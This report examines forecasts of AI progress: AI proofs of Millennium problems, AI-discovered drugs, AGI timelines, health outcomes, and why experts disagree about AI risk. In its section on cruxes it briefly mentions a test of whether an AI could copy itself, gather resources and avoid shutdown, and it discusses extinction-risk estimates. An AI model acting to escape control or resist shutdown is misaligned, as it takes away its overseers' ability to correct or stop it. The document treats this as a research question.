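OpenAI solved one of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent specialists confirmed on 21 November that it is correct. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

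In October OpenAI also proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, accepted the proof and published their assessment in November. But the Millennium problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", which was still open in late November, so this result doesn't solve it.

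Hassabis was off by about two months on the date and wrong about which company would get there first. The sceptics' technical arguments held up poorly, because AI went from school competitions to two Millennium problems in little more than a year. The sceptics may have been partly right about the need for new ideas. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis combined many things people had already toyed with. Mathematicians are still working out how much of Alpöge's proof is new.

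Yet the sceptics may still win under the organisers' wording of the question. The answer is "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports that somebody has found a solution and most of a panel of five specialists agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably could not have been made without it. The institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof an announcement of "historic significance" but said the rules date from a pre-AI era, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

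If the organisers wait for the Clay Institute to apply its own rules, as Mayland assumed, the answer for 2027 is almost certainly "no", because no journal had published a full account of the Riemann proof by early December 2026. Even 2030 is in doubt, because somebody would have to publish by the end of 2028, and in the only earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, the award came more than seven years after the solution. But the organisers' rule requires only a credible report from the institute that a solution exists, and doesn't mention the prize. On that reading, an official statement next year could be enough.

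The choice changes the Brier scores completely (lower is better):

| Forecast | Score if the answer is "no" | Score if the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Typical expert, 10% by 2027 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mayland, 2% by 2027 | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Typical expert, 20% by 2030 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Mayland, 40% by 2030 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The requirement about AI's contribution should be easier to meet. Alpöge has said that Claude often outpaced him. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians for months. If his proof is right, a judge could argue that people would have solved the problem anyway, although the AI's particular argument would still be its own.

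The forecast of 10% by 2027 was much too low as an estimate of what AI could do, but it may prove too high as an estimate of when the Clay Institute would officially recognise a solution. Some experts were answering the first question and others the second, so the median mixes the two.

### What the panel expected from AI-discovered drugs

In the same survey, the experts estimated what share of US spending on recently approved drugs would go to drugs discovered with AI.

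| Year | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | similar | similar |
| 2030 | 5% | similar | similar |
| 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

LEAP describes this as one of the few topics where superforecasters are clearly more optimistic than experts. Experts also disagreed with one another. For 2040, a quarter of them said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

People who gave high figures expected AI to be a standard tool in every drug company by 2040. They pointed to the good Phase I results, and some thought AI might shorten trials or regulators might loosen their rules. Several noted that a few drugs earn most of the money, so one AI-discovered blockbuster could raise the share a lot. People who gave low figures answered that trials and approval take about ten years whoever designs the drug, that the early advantage had disappeared in Phase II, and that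 big companies are slow to change. Some expected AI to produce mainly drugs for rare diseases, which would have small sales.

The definition matters even more here than in mathematics. A drug counts only if its developers relied on AI methods that didn't exist before 2023 and regulators approved it in the year being forecast or the year before. For 2027, that means approvals in 2026 and 2027. A strict reading excludes lirafugratinib and zasocitinib (due for a decision in early 2027) because their developers started long before 2023, so the figure for 2027 will probably be zero.

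Under a loose reading, zasocitinib alone could push the share past the forecast. Regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, so 1.6% of sales from two years of approvals is roughly what one or two average drugs would earn.

The forecast for 2030 also looks high on a strict reading. A company that began searching at the start of 2023, found a candidate in 18 months and then took the median 8.3 years for human testing and review would win approval in late 2032. A cancer drug for patients with a particular biological marker could arrive by mid-2029, since testing and review take about five years for those drugs. To reach 5%, the industry would need several drugs that moved that fast, or one very big seller.

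Timing is no longer the problem by 2040, because a drug that enters trials by 2031 could easily be on the market by then. The gap between 25% and 45% therefore mostly reflects different expectations about how many companies will use AI. If they all do, the share could approach 100% without any change in the number of new drugs or the time they take to develop. A panellist can therefore give a very high figure and still agree with the sceptics about the pace of medicine.

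### AGI by 2050, and a year-end forecast nearly reached in weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute asked again about the pace of AI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a worker in the top tenth. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the worker.

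The organisers asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then asked in what year this would happen, if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but the year 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition. The experts' median answers put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039, half before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives the chance without the condition:

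- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065

The chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the median answers to several questions, and it may not match any one expert's view.

Even so, it is about three decades later than the two to three years that Hassabis gave in October. The wording explains part of the gap. A system that a company keeps for internal use doesn't count, and neither does one that beats people in most occupations but not all. Experts may also take years to agree that a milestone has been reached. But Grace's 2023 respondents said 2047 for a harder milestone that included physical work, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Most of the LEAP experts also expect slower progress than the company heads do.

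Experts' short-range forecasts for AI already look too cautious. In April 2026, the best 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies a doubling every seven months, which was METR's original trend. The same experts gave an even chance that models would reach eight hours by 2030. That is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, or an average of one every 18 to 23 months. They extended the seven-month trend for the rest of the year and then assumed a sharp slowdown. Models would have gone from the Mythos figure to eight hours in about five months at the rate METR estimated in November, a doubling every 3.6 months.

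In the survey of November and December 2025, experts expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

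The experts' longer-range views have changed only a little. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Health if AI progress is rapid

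In June and July 2026 the institute asked what would happen to health if AI progress by 2030 was slow and if it was rapid. This separates the two halves of the dispute, because the panellists had to assume that the optimists were right about AI before saying anything about medicine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers:

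| | 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 | 85 in 2100 | 95 in 2100 |

By these estimates, rapid AI progress would save over a million lives a year. That is still far less than Dario Amodei's essay forecasts for infectious disease, since the panel expects half a million deaths a year from these three diseases two decades after rapid progress. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would be the main influence on these deaths in the near term, and blamed poverty and weak health systems. They could accept Amodei's forecast about discoveries and still expect people to die because they can't get the drugs.

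American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, thanks to antibiotics, vaccines, heart drugs and the decline of smoking. Over the next 77 years, the experts expect it to rise by six years if AI progress is slow and by 16 if it is rapid, only three more than in the previous 77. Amodei's essay, by contrast, suggests a lifespan of about 150.

The experts may be too cautious again, as they were about benchmarks and mathematics. They have a better reason for caution about life expectancy, because each extra year is harder to add once most people already live to old age. Some panellists thought the gains would go mostly to richer Americans. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer, so the United States could gain several years by catching up.

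## Why people who share the evidence still disagree

The survey panellists had access to the same news, yet their estimates of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040 ranged from under 30% to over 80%. Several groups of researchers have brought people with opposing views together, in one case for eight weeks, to find out why they disagree.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

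The most thorough attempt to explain such disagreement was an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together on their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The dispute was about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This is a different question from when AI will cure diseases, but the participants also had to say how fast they expected AI to change the world, and why.

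Eleven of the 22 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field and were worried about AI. The organisers found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The worried group agreed with the optimists about how fast AI would progress, but feared the result.

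Every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change somebody's mind. They also argued on a forum, and the sceptics held question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. These are the two groups' median answers:

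| | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

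Even the small drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said the political response to AI was the reason. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and governments were starting to pay attention.

A simple misunderstanding doesn't explain this result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

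The sceptics and the worried experts both thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all thinking this century, yet their dates for AI taking over from humans were 405 years apart. The sceptics gave later dates because they thought the last few per cent of tasks could take very long to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and physical skills could lag behind mental ones. They also thought societies might decide not to use the technology, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that somebody would develop such AI by 2100 without it spreading widely, and the median worried expert gave 4%.

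### Why the cruxes moved so few people

The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

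People who share the evidence still disagree partly because very confident people must expect most news to barely change their estimates. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1%, for example, can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

Progress in AI also affected the participants' estimates of the risk less than outsiders might expect. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median worried expert gave only 10%. AI has since done so. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the worried experts' was 20% if it happened and 24% if it didn't. So by their own estimates, one of the biggest surprises of 2026 should have changed hardly anyone's mind about the risk.

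These conditional answers were not very stable, though. After considering a future in which AI kills many people in two separate events for about ten minutes, the worried experts said it would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, they gave 17%, which was lower than their original estimate. Several also said new AI policies would hardly affect their views, but then changed their views during the project because of new interest from politicians.

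People in other fields have changed their minds more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together. The people arguing about AI mostly relied on each other's arguments, so it isn't very surprising that they changed their minds less.

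### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on AI that does AI research. Some participants looked for questions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't find any. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, then brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Asterisk published their statement as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

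The six writers, Carlini included, defined *strong AGI* as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do, only faster and cheaper. They then agreed that:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology and spread gradually.
- If companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all.
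- AI may match or beat experts on almost all current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

They disagreed about what happens after that. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think the system would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI has automated AI research.

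Parts of the statement already look wrong. The six expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to discover new science by itself, but OpenAI's models were already producing important new mathematics in 2026. The *AI 2027* group also now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so its members might no longer agree that strong AGI is unlikely before 2029. If that forecast is right, the two sides will find out who was wrong much sooner than they expected when they signed.

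### One word for several milestones

Some disagreements shrink when people define their terms, like the one between OpenAI's president and Demis Hassabis over whether AGI has arrived. Carlini and his co-writers noted that different uses of "strong AGI" had caused a lot of confusion, so they defined what they meant by it.

The same goes for part of the dispute about medicine, since Dario Amodei's essay is mainly about the number of discoveries, while Vas Narasimhan's eight-year estimate is about how long one drug takes.

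But the participants in the adversarial collaboration all answered the same written question about AI displacing humans, and their dates were still four centuries apart. A shared definition also wouldn't reconcile Narasimhan's view with Amodei's claim to investors that cancer would be a relic of the past in less than a decade.

### A new tool or a new kind of worker

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The worried experts started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that a much more intelligent AI would wipe people out or that people would survive alongside it.

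Forecasts of progress also depend on the choice of reference class. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about AI's present role in AI research. To some it looked like the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964. Others compared it to programmers moving from machine code to modern programming languages, or to the arrival of the spreadsheet. In medicine, the choice is whether to see AI as Amodei's virtual biologist or to class it with earlier laboratory tools such as gene sequencers.

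A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns this choice into numbers. If something has happened *s* times in *n* comparable cases, the rule estimates the chance that it happens next time as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Suppose a sceptic counts 18 earlier laboratory tools (an invented number) that people hoped would transform medicine, none of which sped it up tenfold. The rule gives 1/20, or 5%. An optimist who thinks none of those tools resembles an artificial scientist has no comparable cases, so *n* is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, or 50%.

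Neither number is very reliable. The optimist's 50% only reflects ignorance, and the same rule would also give 50% to a hundredfold speed-up, leaving no probability for speed-ups between tenfold and a hundredfold. The sceptic's 18 tools all went through the same kind of trials under the same regulators, so they provide much less evidence than 18 independent tests would.

### How the same evidence moves two people

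Say the optimist starts at 50% and the sceptic at 5% for a tenfold speed-up of medicine. Both then see a piece of evidence and agree that it is three times likelier if the speed-up is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule tells them what to do:

new odds = old odds × 3

The optimist's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or from 50% to 75%. The sceptic's go from 1:19 to 3:19, or from 5% to about 14%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 45 to about 61 percentage points. The table continues the example with more evidence of the same strength.

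| Pieces of evidence | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 1 | 75% | 14% | 61 |
| 2 | 90% | 32% | 58 |
| 3 | 96% | 59% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 93% | 7 |

Five pieces of evidence would bring the optimist and the sceptic close together, but only if the pieces are independent, and people often count one event several times. A new model, its benchmark scores and the forecasts it changes are nearly one piece of evidence. Strong evidence is also rare in medicine. If the optimist expects 80% of AI-discovered drugs to pass Phase III and the sceptic expects 58%, one success is only about 1.4 times likelier if the optimist is right. It would take three or four consecutive successes to count as much as one row of the table, and they would only show that AI picks better drugs, which is a much weaker claim than a tenfold speed-up.

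*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same probabilities must end with the same probability if they all know each other's conclusions and know that everyone is rational. People who keep disagreeing therefore either started with different probabilities or doubt each other's reasoning.

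Both seem to be true of the people who argued about AI risk. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds by 2030. One of the most informative questions for the worried experts was whether leading AI safety researchers would change their minds, but the answer wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's view at all. One sceptic wrote that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

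People can also disagree about which way a piece of evidence points. Ten of the 22 participants said that economic growth above 15% in a single year would imply a higher risk of catastrophe, eight said it would imply a lower risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Each group of participants included some people of each opinion.

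### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Optimists often suspect that sceptics simply don't believe AI will become very capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners tested something close to this by surveying 69 leading economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers asked how fast AI would progress and what would happen to the economy under each of several scenarios for AI.

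This allows a *variance decomposition*, which splits the spread of opinion into disagreement about how likely each scenario is (variance between scenarios) and disagreement about its economic effects (variance within scenarios). Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about the effects. Only 5.2% of the variance was between scenarios, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

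The economists expected quite modest effects even if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030. In that case, they predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, so the economy would double in about 20 years instead of 29. That is a big change by historical standards, but much smaller than what most people who expect an intelligence explosion have in mind. The *AI 2027* group replies that the sceptics are wrong about the obstacles. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress.

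The survey was about the economy, so it can't show how opinion on medicine divides. Ruxandra Teslo's objection to one-year trials suggests the split might be similar, since she could accept any forecast about AI's ability to design drugs and still expect trials to be slow.

### Trust in benchmarks or only in outcomes

The two sides of the joint statement agreed that AI would soon do as well as experts on most benchmarks, but they drew different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model that solves every problem on a programming test may still be a long way from replacing a programmer. The *AI 2027* team accepts that tests differ from real work but thinks the gap is smaller, and it treats some tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

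Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can make AI look either better or worse than it is, so they have tried giving agents real jobs. In their first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. They report that it made two errors, one of which a person had to fix.

Optimists will notice that the agent got an app into the store, while sceptics will notice that it needed help. A test like this settles more of the disagreement if both sides predict the result beforehand. This result is also hard to dismiss as hype because the team included leading sceptics.

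Toner and colleagues warn that new data on AI research may not settle the argument, because the two camps make different assumptions about how research works. Suppose a company reported that AI was doing 80% of its research tasks and that progress was 1.5 times as fast as before. People who expect an explosion would say that AI would soon do the other 20%, while people who expect a plateau would say that the company had found its bottleneck. METR (2025) also acknowledged that people disagree a good deal about what its kind of measurement implies.

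### Money, careers and who gets asked

Both sides have money at stake, but career choice also affects their views, less obviously. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work in the field, where they spend years watching models do things that experts had called impossible. Somebody who has spent 30 years developing drugs has watched more than nine in ten candidates fail in trials, often after promising early results. Both can be honest about what they have seen, and each has colleagues who have seen the same.

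The organisers of the adversarial collaboration chose participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. One contributor to Astral Codex Ten had already lowered their estimate of AI risk because of superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament, and declined to lower it again when superforecasters gave the same answer in the collaboration. That was sensible, because the collaboration's sceptics had come from the tournament.

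*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group, including staff of AI companies and the general public, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and yearly economic growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% over the medium run. Such similar answers across groups are evidence against the idea that people simply forecast what suits their employer or their finances, at least for the typical member of each group and over the next few years. They are weaker evidence about company heads speaking to investors.

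### Whether one side is simply biased

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI in the 2022 tournament gave extreme forecasts for distant questions but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others would be. The researchers suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already think when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. This may also be true of an executive who promises cures in ten years.

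But someone who expects exponential growth would also give ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for later. Suppose one forecaster thinks an ability doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every seven. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.6 after six months and 86 after five years. So extreme long-term forecasts alongside ordinary short-term ones don't prove bias by themselves. Overestimating how many people agree with you is harder to explain without bias.

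Sceptics have also made forecasting errors. Superforecasters badly underestimated how well AI would do at the Mathematical Olympiad, and most experts expected COVID-19 vaccines to arrive later than they did. Both groups probably relied too heavily on how slow progress usually is. But the same habit would have helped them forecast progress on cancer in 1971 and on an HIV vaccine in 1984. Superforecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology, which suggests they aren't generally biased against new inventions.

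Personality may play some part. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and some early readers guessed that the worried experts were more open to new experiences. The researchers would like to study whether such traits affect forecast accuracy. A biased person can still be right, so finding a bias wouldn't show when the cures will come.

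### What is left without definitions and incentives

Even if everybody answered the same precise question and nobody had money at stake, people would still disagree about how far to trust an argument that has several steps and no precedent. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried experts were willing to follow such arguments, while the sceptics thought reality usually turns out more complicated than theory and wanted a demonstration. Everybody involved knew that both approaches sometimes fail.

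Optimists and sceptics would also still disagree about whether a very capable AI could get round the slow parts of the world, such as trials, factories and institutions, or would have to wait for them. Evidence about how capable AI has become cannot answer that directly. In AI research the answer may come within a year or two, because companies can change their own routines and measure the results. It will take longer in medicine, because drugs that advanced AI has chosen must first go through human trials.

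Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, when both groups can be scored on them. Rosenberg and colleagues don't claim to know how much a good score should increase trust in that group's forecasts for 2100.
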